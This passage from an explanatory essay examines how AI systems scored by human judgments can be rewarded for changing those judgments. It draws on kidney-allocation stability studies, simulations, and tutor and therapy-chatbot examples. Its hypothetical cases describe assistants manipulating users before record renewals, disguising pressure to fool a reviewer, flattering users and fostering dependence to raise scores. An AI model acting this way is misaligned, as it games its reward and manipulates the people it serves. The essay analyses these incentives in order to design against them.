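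The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In the shopping task, raters saw the outcome that mattered, which was whether the television had 8K resolution. In the loan task, the outcome score rewarded what the designers had forbidden. Hindsight helps when people can recognize a good outcome but have trouble predicting it, but it is dangerous when a system can produce outcomes that look good for the wrong reasons.

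More information doesn't always improve a judgment either. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) examined how models acting as judges scored 2,849 actions by other agents as they saw more of what followed. In one task, an agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, but put it away before heating it. After seeing the immediate result, the judge raised its score for putting the mug away too early to 0.90 and lowered its score for opening the microwave to 0.18. It raised the microwave score to 0.66 after seeing the agent heat the mug, and to 0.76 after seeing the whole sequence. A rater who sees only the next consequence may therefore judge less accurately than one who sees none.

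For some tasks, a developer can score a system by later outcomes that the system had no chance to influence. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to forecast events using only information from before a certain date, then scores the forecasts by what happened afterward. The events are over before training starts, so the forecasts cannot affect them. In contrast, when a chatbot advises a user about a quarrel with her sister, the advice may affect how the quarrel ends.

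## Moral judgments measured again and again

A chatbot can't influence ratings that people gave before it existed. But those people may later change their minds for reasons unrelated to it. A record's *staleness* is how far such changes have moved a person's judgment from the recorded one. To measure how quickly a record goes stale, researchers can ask people the same moral questions several times, with no AI trying to persuade them in between.

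### Who should get the kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues showed people pairs of invented patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list, their dependents and their past violent crimes.

Each session had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a new order so that people would be less likely to recognize them. People could complete up to five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. The 132 who completed all five took a little over eight days.

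The repeated pairs varied in difficulty. In the two easiest, seven facts favored one patient and one favored the other. In the two hardest, four facts favored each patient. In one of these, patient A had waited nine years, had two dependents and no crimes, and would gain ten years of life. Patient B had waited seven years, had four dependents and two crimes, and would gain fifteen.

On average, participants departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Two answers to the same question differ more often than that, since either could be the unusual one. Someone who gives her usual answer 80% of the time will give two different answers 32% of the time when asked twice.

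An earlier, smaller experiment had similar results. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, the 52 participants analyzed gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, but only 86% to 88% of the time when people disagreed. Accidental choices probably explain little of this inconsistency, because a window asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials.

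Other moral questions seem no more stable. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others were about as stable as answers to the items on two moral questionnaires.

### Models of one person on different days

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each participant's 60 answers in each session, much as a developer fits a reward model to ratings. They then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients, using

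$$\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agreed and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agreed on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, the score is 0.6. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation with time was weak (−0.12).

The researchers divided participants at the median twice, once by how steady their answers were and once by how steady their models were.

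| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important fact |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Did the same, but began by using more facts |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Kept using many facts, with little change |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Kept using many facts and changed their weights |

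These differences affected how well an AI could predict people's answers. When the researchers trained a separate neural network on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group in the last row than for the group in the first. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers had a gap of 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

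The researchers also trained networks on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the least steady group, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four such tests. But the increase was small. For networks trained on the first session, the fitted trend rises by less than one percentage point each time the number of later questions doubles, while the gap between the most and least steady groups was about ten points from the start. Over a week, then, the age of the record explained little of the difficulty in predicting these people.

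### Telling noise from a change of view

Keswani and colleagues want an AI to follow real changes in someone's moral view and ignore changes caused by tiredness or inattention. They argue that the inconsistency in their study isn't just random noise, because participants were less consistent when they found a pair harder, used more facts, or took longer to answer.

The link with difficulty is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person with a fixed view would also show it if her choices were somewhat random. Suppose she scores each patient and chooses between two of them by the formula that reward models use. She picks the higher-scoring patient 95% of the time if the scores differ by 3, but only 62% of the time if they differ by 0.5, so she often contradicts herself on the close pair even though her view never changes.

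The shifting models are also hard to interpret, because 60 answers don't determine a person's rule exactly. Boerstler and colleagues checked this by generating answers from a fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions of these answers agreed with each other only about 88% of the time, compared with about 80% for real people. Fitting error therefore accounts for more than half of the disagreement between a person's models. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session, but random variation around a fixed rule could also produce it.

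Keswani and colleagues report that the least steady group showed large shifts in the weight they gave each fact, and that these shifts grew from session to session. The measure adds up the changes between consecutive sessions, so it can only grow, even if someone's weights move back and forth around the same values. The size of the shifts distinguishes this group from the others, but the growth doesn't show that anyone moved steadily toward a new view.

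The clearest sign of systematic change is that the steadier participants came to rely more on one fact. Random noise probably wouldn't push so many people in the same direction. Keswani and colleagues give two possible explanations. One is that people got tired and took a shortcut, in which case the designer should prefer their early answers. The other is that they worked out what they cared about by making choices, which would make the later answers better. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

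Asking people what influenced their judgments helps only to some extent. At the end of the fifth session, participants rated how much each fact had influenced them. The steadier participants tended to name more facts than their choices seemed to depend on. Rehren looked for changes of mind that people had made for reasons, and found that reasons couldn't easily explain most of the changes.

The timing of repeated questions could provide better evidence. People have little chance to reconsider their moral views within a 22-minute session, so disagreement between two answers in the same session is mostly noise. If answers disagree more often between sessions than within one, the excess suggests real change, particularly if the new answer then persists. The kidney study's measure of stability combines repeats within a session with repeats across sessions.

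### Slow change across a population

A week of questions can't show changes that take years. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, whose single-user model showed that lock-in doesn't require a reward, also simulates 1,000 users, each with an assistant. Sixty numbers describe each user's values, 40 for society as a whole and 20 for her own group. Current conditions and the assistant still pull on her values, but her neighbors in a social network also pull them toward their own, and her values change slightly at random.

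The researchers call the assistant's pull *alignment strength*, although it measures the assistant's influence on its user, not how well it serves her. When conditions drift, this pull causes a lag that neighbors don't make up for. The researchers prove that if everyone faces the same conditions, social influence doesn't change how far the average user lags, because the pulls between neighbors cancel out.

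In one run, conditions changed abruptly at step 30. The population recovered quickly with an alignment strength of 0.1. With a strength of 0.5, it remained far from the new conditions, but people kept using their assistants because in this model they stop only when an assistant fails to match their own values.

The researchers describe the second population as trapped, but the run ended at step 150 and may have been too short to show it recovering. Under the model's equations and default settings, the slow part of the recovery takes about 128 steps to close 63% of the gap at a strength of 0.5, compared with 46 steps at 0.1 and 20 with no assistant. The researchers also prove that the population always recovers eventually after a single change in conditions.

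That proof requires the assistant to keep updating its record. If it never does, the same equations imply that a user with the default settings moves only a third of the way to the new conditions and stays there. In this model, a permanent record can therefore keep people from ever fully adjusting, which is a form of lock-in, while updating the record slowly just delays them.

Conditions may themselves depend on people's values, since laws and institutions respond to them. In an extended version of the model, society then changes at a fraction

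$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

of the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. Here $\kappa$ is how strongly institutions follow people's values, $w$ is how fast people learn from experience, $\alpha$ is alignment strength and $\lambda$ is how fast assistants update. If $\kappa$ equals $w$, society moves at half speed without assistants. It moves at a third with the default assistants, and at a seventh if their pull is five times as strong.

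These results all rest on assumptions about how people change, not on data. The researchers acknowledge that the model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, which attachment to older values might help people resist. They also give everyone an assistant and use the same settings for all users. A step has no fixed length in days, so the simulation can't show how often a designer should renew a real record.

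### How long a record lasts

Suppose 2% of a person's judgments change each month and don't change back. After a year, $0.98^{12}$, or about 78%, of the original record is still accurate. If the designer renews the record every three months, at least $0.98^3$, or about 94%, is accurate at any time.

The 2% rate is made up, and we can't get a measured rate from the kidney studies because their figures mix real changes in judgment with random variation in answers, which doesn't accumulate. If 10% of a person's judgments really changed every two days, only about a fifth of those on record would remain unchanged after a month. But if she merely gives an unusual answer 10% of the time, her record will be as accurate in a year as it is today.

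Noise and staleness therefore need different remedies. For noise, the designer can ask the same question several times and record the majority answer. If a person gives her usual answer 80% of the time, the designer will record it 80% of the time by asking once, about 90% by asking three times, and about 94% by asking five times. For staleness, the designer has to ask again later. Comparing one earlier answer with one later answer can be misleading, because 32% of this person's contested judgments would appear to have changed even if none had.

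An average rate can also hide which judgments go out of date. Suppose a fifth of the judgments are contested and change at 10% a month, while the rest never change. The average at the start is still 2%, and about 86% of the record is unchanged after a year. But only 28% of the contested judgments are unchanged, and the designer probably needed a record of the contested judgments most.

### What each renewal lets in

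A renewed record includes any influence the assistant has had since the last one. If the assistant changes 1% of the person's judgments each month, then after a year it will have changed about 11% of them at least once. Renewing the record monthly instead of quarterly adds each change to it sooner but doesn't reduce this share.

How training assigns credit determines whether the assistant has an incentive to cause these changes. In the dinner example, suppose the designer renews the user's judgment after the fifth evening. The assistant can serve four varied meals, spend the fifth evening talking her out of her taste for variety, and serve pasta from the sixth evening on.

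| What counts toward the score | Plain help | Shaping on evening 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten evenings, using the renewed judgment from evening 6 | 60 | 69 |
| Only the five evenings before renewal | 30 | 24 |
| All ten evenings, using the original judgment | 60 | 39 |

Renewal restores the incentive in the first row because the assistant gets credit on the fifth evening for ratings that its persuasion has raised. Shaping loses the assistant 6 points that evening and gains it 3 on each later one, so it raises the total score if at least three evenings follow the renewal.

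The method in the second row removes the incentive by ending credit at the renewal date, so it also gives no credit for cooking lessons whose benefits come later. The method in the third row still counts later benefits, because the renewed judgment applies only to actions chosen after the renewal. This is current-reward-function optimization with less frequent updates, so it has the same weakness. The assistant may still gain by influencing what the user herself does later, or by preventing a change that the next renewal would record.

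Credit can also come from outside the training algorithm, as it did when a simulation copied the recommenders with the most clicks. Suppose a developer renews users' judgments every quarter and, after a year, keeps whichever of two assistants has the higher total score. This favors the assistant that made its users easier to please, even if training gave each one credit only for scores from before the next renewal.

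### Choosing when and whom to ask

A fixed schedule limits how old the record can get, and the assistant can't delay a renewal by keeping its user satisfied. But it can learn the dates, and an assistant with the incentive in the first row could wait to persuade the user until the days just before a renewal, when a short-lived effect would be enough. Drawing the date at random within each quarter would make this harder without making renewals less frequent on average.

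Renewal at the person's request works best for changes she notices. The user whose exhausting new job makes her prefer pasta can say so that week, instead of eating varied meals until the quarter ends. But she is less likely to request a renewal after a gradual change, and in the simulation people went on trusting assistants that had fallen behind along with them. The assistant may also affect whether she asks. If it gets credit for later scores, it gains by suggesting a renewal just after persuading her, or by discouraging one when her opinion has turned against it. A designer could send requests through a separate channel and repeat the questions a few days later, which would also filter out some noise.

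People who have never used the system can give judgments free of its direct influence, but they may not share the user's views. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, models of two different people agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 80% for models of the same person on different days. The real difference is probably larger, because the researchers fitted each same-person model to only one session, which leaves more room for fitting error than using all of a person's sessions, as they did when comparing different people.

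A designer could instead use people who haven't been exposed to the AI only to estimate how judgments are changing, and adjust the user's own earlier record for that change. If those people's approval of some practice has risen by 5 points, the designer might assume that the user's would have risen by the same amount without the AI. This could account for the effects of a new law or a widely reported discovery, but not for changes particular to the user, such as a new job.

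The designer would also need to question the same unexposed people each time. *Is utilitarian sacrifice becoming more morally permissible?* (Hannikainen, 2018) reports that a panel who judged moral dilemmas again after eight years showed no overall change, but a more recent sample matched for age was more willing to endorse sacrificing some people to save others. A designer who recruited new people for each renewal could mistake this generational difference for people changing their minds, and adjust the records of users whose views had stayed the same.

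Even a fixed panel may not stay unexposed for long. Its members talk to people who use the system, and in the simulation, neighbors pass on the values that their assistants have reinforced. The more widely people use a system, the harder it is to find anyone whose judgment it hasn't influenced.

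## Tutors and therapy chatbots: when the person should change

Tutors and therapy chatbots work only if their users end up judging some things differently. Scoring these systems by users' earlier judgments leaves out much of what they are for, but the system has partly shaped any judgment users make afterwards. A designer could therefore still use the wrong judgment, even after regularly renewing the record of people's judgments or finding judges the system has never influenced.

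### Charlie's chatbot

Carroll and colleagues give an example about a user called Charlie (not the Charlie who drank too little water). Developers fit a reward model to his present preferences, then use its scores to train a therapy chatbot in long simulated conversations. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy thought patterns, we can expect the chatbot to encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

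In a made-up example, Charlie believes that friends who are slow to answer his messages dislike him. He rates a session 8 when the chatbot agrees with him and 3 when it asks what else might explain the delay. After two sessions of such questions, he would see their point and rate each later session of questions 9.

| Behavior over 20 sessions | Charlie's initial judgment | His judgment at each session |
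|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 160 | 160 |
| Questions | 60 | 168 |

Agreement scores higher than questions by Charlie's initial judgment, however long the therapy lasts, but questions score higher by the judgment he holds at each session if there are at least 13 sessions. The second column would look the same if the chatbot had spent two sessions convincing him that he couldn't cope without it, and he then rated its reassurance 9, so the total shows that he became easier to satisfy but not whether he got better.

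### A student who only wants the answers

A student signs up with an AI tutor for help with her geometry homework. She wants finished answers and can't see why anyone would bother with proofs. A good tutor might change her in three ways:

- She gains *information*, such as the fact that half the marks in her exam are for proofs.
- She gains *skill*, and can now write a proof herself.
- She acquires a new *value*, and starts to care why a result is true as well as what mark she gets.

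A fixed judgment works well when a student learns something new if the designer fixes what she values and lets her beliefs update. She wanted a good mark from the start, so once she knows about the exam, she has reason to prefer proofs.

Skill is harder to separate from taste. *Recognising the importance of preference change* distinguishes capability from preference and measures capability by performance, but it also notes that people tend to prefer activities they find easier. Practice may therefore make the student like proofs as well as making her better at them. A tutor scored by her original wish for a good mark would still teach her to write proofs, because the skill earns marks, but it would get no credit for her later enjoyment of proofs.

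The new value is the main problem for a fixed judgment. Scoring the tutor by the student's original judgment gives it no reason to do more than raise her marks, so it might just drill her on the proofs that examiners set most often. Scoring it by her later judgment rewards it for making her enthusiastic in whatever way is easiest, perhaps by praising weak proofs until she thinks she is gifted. She might reasonably take a trusted teacher's word that proofs are worth the effort, but she can't yet say how much they are worth to her.

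### Fixing values and correcting beliefs

Charlie may be more like the student who didn't know about the exam than the one who didn't care about proofs. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to say that someone's reward function has changed when only his beliefs about the world have changed. They suggest that a designer could score each event as the person would if his beliefs were correct.

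Suppose Charlie wants to keep friends who like him and let go of those who don't. When a friend goes silent, Charlie can drop him or call him.

| Charlie's choice | The friend dislikes him | The friend is busy |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the friend | 5 | −10 |
| Call the friend | −4 | 10 |

Charlie is 80% sure that the friend dislikes him, so he values dropping the friend at 2 and calling at −1.2. If the true probability is 10%, dropping the friend is worth −8.5 and calling is worth 8.6. These corrected scores still use Charlie's own values, so the chatbot should suggest the call and explain why his estimate is too high. As with simulated hindsight, the 10% estimate has to come from a source the chatbot can't affect.

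The main difficulty is distinguishing Charlie's beliefs from his values. *Recognising the importance of preference change* cites a 2018 formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can learn both how rational a person is and what he prefers by observing him without making normative assumptions. If Charlie rates agreement highly, he may sincerely believe that his friends dislike him, or he may suspect otherwise and enjoy hearing that he is right. The ratings are the same in both cases, but correcting his beliefs would change them only in the first.

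Carroll and colleagues accept that any way of drawing this line involves a normative choice. A person who refuses breakfast because he has just eaten clearly hasn't changed his values. But if Charlie thinks he isn't worth anyone's time, it is unclear whether he has made a factual error or has a low opinion of himself that facts can't prove or disprove. Under this approach, the chatbot may tell him that his friend is probably busy, but it has no clear permission to try to improve his opinion of himself, which may be what he most needs help with.

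### What Charlie can agree to in advance

Charlie may dislike the chatbot's questions today and still want to become less suspicious. *Recognising the importance of preference change* uses the term *meta-preference* for a preference about which preferences to have, and distinguishes it from a preference about how one's preferences form. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that recommenders should learn users' meta-preferences, because users often consent to a recommender changing what they like. Preventing every change would go against those users' wishes.

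Before the first session, a designer could ask Charlie which methods he will allow. He might allow questions, exercises and a review of his old messages, and forbid exaggeration, hidden techniques and anything that keeps him away from his friends. Charlie wouldn't have to decide what he should think at the end. The designer would then score each of the chatbot's steps by whether it fits what he had allowed.

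Whether this restores the incentive depends on what the score includes. If it covers only the methods, the chatbot gains nothing by changing Charlie's later opinion of it. If he also asked to become less suspicious and the score rewards that result, the chatbot gains by making him seem less suspicious, perhaps by teaching him which answers sound like recovery. But if the score leaves out the result, a chatbot could ask permitted questions for a year and get full marks without helping him.

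Charlie may also give or refuse permission for bad reasons. If he thinks suspicion protects him, he may forbid any question about it. There is little reason to think his opinion about changing is sounder than his opinion about his friends. *Recognising the importance of preference change* warns that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

A common reply is to use the permission Charlie would give if he were calm, rational and well informed. But choosing those conditions requires a view about which of his states of mind to trust, and some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) similarly point out that a theory of preferences can't determine what counts as full information, so someone has to bring in a judgment from outside the theory.

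Even if Charlie forbids the questions, this approach does better than scoring the chatbot by his approval. His refusal limits what the chatbot may do to change him, but the chatbot still isn't rewarded for agreeing with him. The chatbot can help him with something else without saying that his friends dislike him.

### Giving weight to other selves

Charlie's refusal matters less if his future self's judgment also counts. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew works out how this could apply to *nudges*, ways of presenting a choice that make people more likely to pick one option without removing the others. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudges, proposed judging a nudge by whether people would consider themselves better off afterwards. Like final reward, this test fails when a nudge changes the values people use to judge it.

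Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, argues that asking people both before and after a change isn't enough either. In one example, a man without children is deciding whether to adopt. He values a life as a parent at 128 and a life without children at 120. If he adopts, he will value his life as a parent at only 12, but he will value the alternative even less, at 8. He would prefer parenthood both before and after adopting, so a rule like ParetoUD, which requires only this, would allow pushing him to adopt. Yet it seems wrong to push him into a life that he will value so little.

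Pettigrew instead takes a weighted average of how much each self values the life it is living or would live:

$$G = w_{\text{now}}\,u_{\text{now}} + w_{\text{later}}\,u_{\text{later}}.$$

Each self normally gets some weight, but a person may give none to a self whose values he finds morally abhorrent. He may owe extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices for him and may give less to a future self he doesn't recognize himself in. Pettigrew considers a nudge legitimate if these averages favor it both before and after the nudge.

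If the man gives his present self three quarters of the weight, adoption scores $0.75\times128+0.25\times12=99$. Staying without children scores 120, since his values wouldn't change, so the nudge fails the test.

In a companion example, a man values a life without children at 12 and parenthood at 8, but as a parent he would value his life at 128. With the same weights, adoption scores 38 against 12, so the nudge passes the test. This is awkward because Pettigrew introduced the example as a nudge that seems illegitimate. The man's later enthusiasm as a parent outweighs his present objection, and with these weights any later value above 24 would outweigh it.

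The same thing could happen to Charlie. Say he values his present life at 60 and a less suspicious one at 40, but after honest therapy he would value the less suspicious life at 90. If his present self and his self after therapy have equal weight, therapy scores 65, which is above 60, so the chatbot may go ahead. If his present self has three quarters of the weight, therapy scores only 52.5, and the chatbot should leave him as he is.

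In the second case, the chatbot can change the verdict in two ways. It can make the later Charlie so contented that he values his life above 120, which honest therapy wouldn't achieve. Or it can get the present Charlie to identify more with his future self, since therapy comes out ahead once that self has more than 40% of the weight. Recording the weights before the first session stops the chatbot from changing the verdict by shifting them, but not by changing how much the later Charlie values his life. Pettigrew also points out that many people haven't settled on any weights, so there may be nothing to record.

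A stronger view would give no weight to a person's earlier desires and judgments once the person has given them up. Derek's case, which comes from Parfit, raises the question of whether a man who once wanted above all to write poetry has any reason to write it after the desire has gone. On this view, Derek's assistant should stop encouraging him as soon as he hates being a poet, and Charlie's chatbot should stop agreeing with him once he has questioned his suspicions.

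But this gives the chatbot no guidance on what it may do while Charlie still has them. It also rewards persuasion, because any wish the chatbot talks him out of stops counting against the chatbot. A more cautious version would stop counting an old desire only if the person gave it up for a good reason. Charlie's suspicion would stop counting if he dropped it after learning that his friends had been busy, but not if the chatbot had worn him down.

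### How the change came about

This makes the verdict depend on the process that produced the new judgment. A weighted average counts a later self's values in the same way whether they came from therapy or manipulation. Pettigrew observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that philosophers have discussed at length what changing preferences mean for rational choice but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy.

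The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones. Charlie's original chatbot prevents a legitimate change when it reinforces a way of thinking he was about to question.

A natural test of whether a change is legitimate is how far the person directs it himself. He should know what is happening and be able to slow it down or stop it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* reports a related argument against subliminal influence: people can't correctly understand why they have a preference if they were unaware of the process that caused it. By this standard, Charlie's chatbot may ask him questions if it explains their purpose and makes it easy for him to leave, but it must not flatter him to keep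 him talking. The geometry tutor may try to interest its student in proofs if it is honest about the quality of her work.

Self-direction comes in degrees, and the people who most need help may have the least of it. A severely depressed patient may be unable to direct his own treatment, and schoolchildren rarely choose their lessons. People can also start something freely, such as using an addictive app, and later lose the ability to stop.

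A system's records may not contain the information needed to apply such a test. Edelman and colleagues note that a preference ranking doesn't include reasons, so a value that someone has reconsidered looks the same as one that has drifted under pressure. They propose richer models that represent why people value things, but acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

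Rewarding a chatbot for legitimate change brings back, in another form, the incentive to manipulate people. For example, it might earn 1 point whenever Charlie changes his mind and a human reviewer judges the change legitimate. Suppose the reviewer approves 90% of the changes that come from honest questions and 50% of those that come from disguised pressure.

| Method | Chance that Charlie changes his mind | Chance that the change passes | Average score |
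|---|---|---|---|
| Honest questions | 50% | 90% | 0.45 |
| Disguised pressure | 95% | 50% | 0.475 |

The chatbot scores slightly higher with disguised pressure than with honest questions, even though the reviewer catches half of the pressure. Subtracting 1 point for each change that fails would lower the average score for pressure to 0 and leave honest questions at 0.40. But if the chatbot learned to disguise pressure well enough that 90% of those changes passed, pressure would score 0.76 even with the penalty. A designer could instead use the test only to rule out methods and give no points for changing Charlie's mind. That weakens the incentive to make a change look legitimate, but the chatbot then needs another incentive to help him change.

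### Limits on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran combine several of these ideas in an approach called Constructive Alignment. The system tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being over the whole interaction, but it must stay within five limits on how it affects the person, which they also call meta-preferences. The last column applies these limits to Charlie.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it means for Charlie |
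|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict among his wants, goals, commitments and values | The chatbot shouldn't satisfy his wish to be right at the cost of friendships he values |
| Reflective endorsement | His dissatisfaction at the end with how things went | He should be able to look back on the therapy without serious regret |
| Bounded influence | How far and how fast his preferences change, compared with a baseline | The chatbot shouldn't transform him in a single session |
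| Epistemic integrity | Growth in the factual errors that shape his preferences | The chatbot shouldn't make him more certain that silent friends dislike him |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options while his preferences are unclear | The chatbot shouldn't help him cut off his friends |

The limit on factual errors is the clearest improvement on a fixed judgment, because it rules out agreement that strengthens Charlie's false belief, even if he rates that agreement highly. But it requires only that his errors not grow, so a chatbot could comply by changing the subject whenever he mentioned his friends. Kanwal and Tran say that a system may also help reduce errors where reliable evidence exists, and that the limit doesn't apply to moral disagreements.

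Reflective endorsement is open to the same abuse as final reward, because if the chatbot made Charlie dependent, he might look back without regret. Because endorsement is a limit rather than a reward, the chatbot gains nothing by reducing his regret further once it is within the tolerance. But the chatbot still gains by bringing his regret within the tolerance if that lets it follow a higher-scoring course. The estimate of his well-being has a similar weakness, since the system infers it from his behavior, feedback and language, all of which the chatbot can influence.

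The protection against this comes mainly from bounded influence. In symbols, the system must keep

$$\sum_t d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le B,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ is the system's policy, $\pi_0$ is a baseline policy, $d$ measures the distance between the average preferences under each, and $B$ is the total influence allowed. A second cap limits the distance at any one step. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting. It might be minimal intervention in some cases, while for an educational system it might be a human tutor.

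The choice of baseline can reverse which chatbot is penalized in Charlie's case. Suppose his suspicion is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and would stay there without treatment, while a human therapist would lower it by 0.04 in each of ten sessions. If the baseline is no treatment, a chatbot that does as well as the therapist uses up $0.04+0.08+\dots+0.40=2.2$ of the allowed influence, and one that leaves his suspicion unchanged uses none. If the baseline is the therapist, the two amounts are swapped.

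The formula also compares averages, which can hide possible changes that cancel out. If a technique were equally likely to raise or lower Charlie's suspicion by 0.3 compared with the baseline, the average would stay the same and the technique would use up none of the allowance. A designer could avoid this by comparing the full range of outcomes.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing course involves serious harm, as in addiction or violence. A human therapist is a more sensible baseline for Charlie, and developers could estimate a therapist's usual effect from patients who have never used the chatbot. But Charlie may need to change more than the average patient does, or in a different way.
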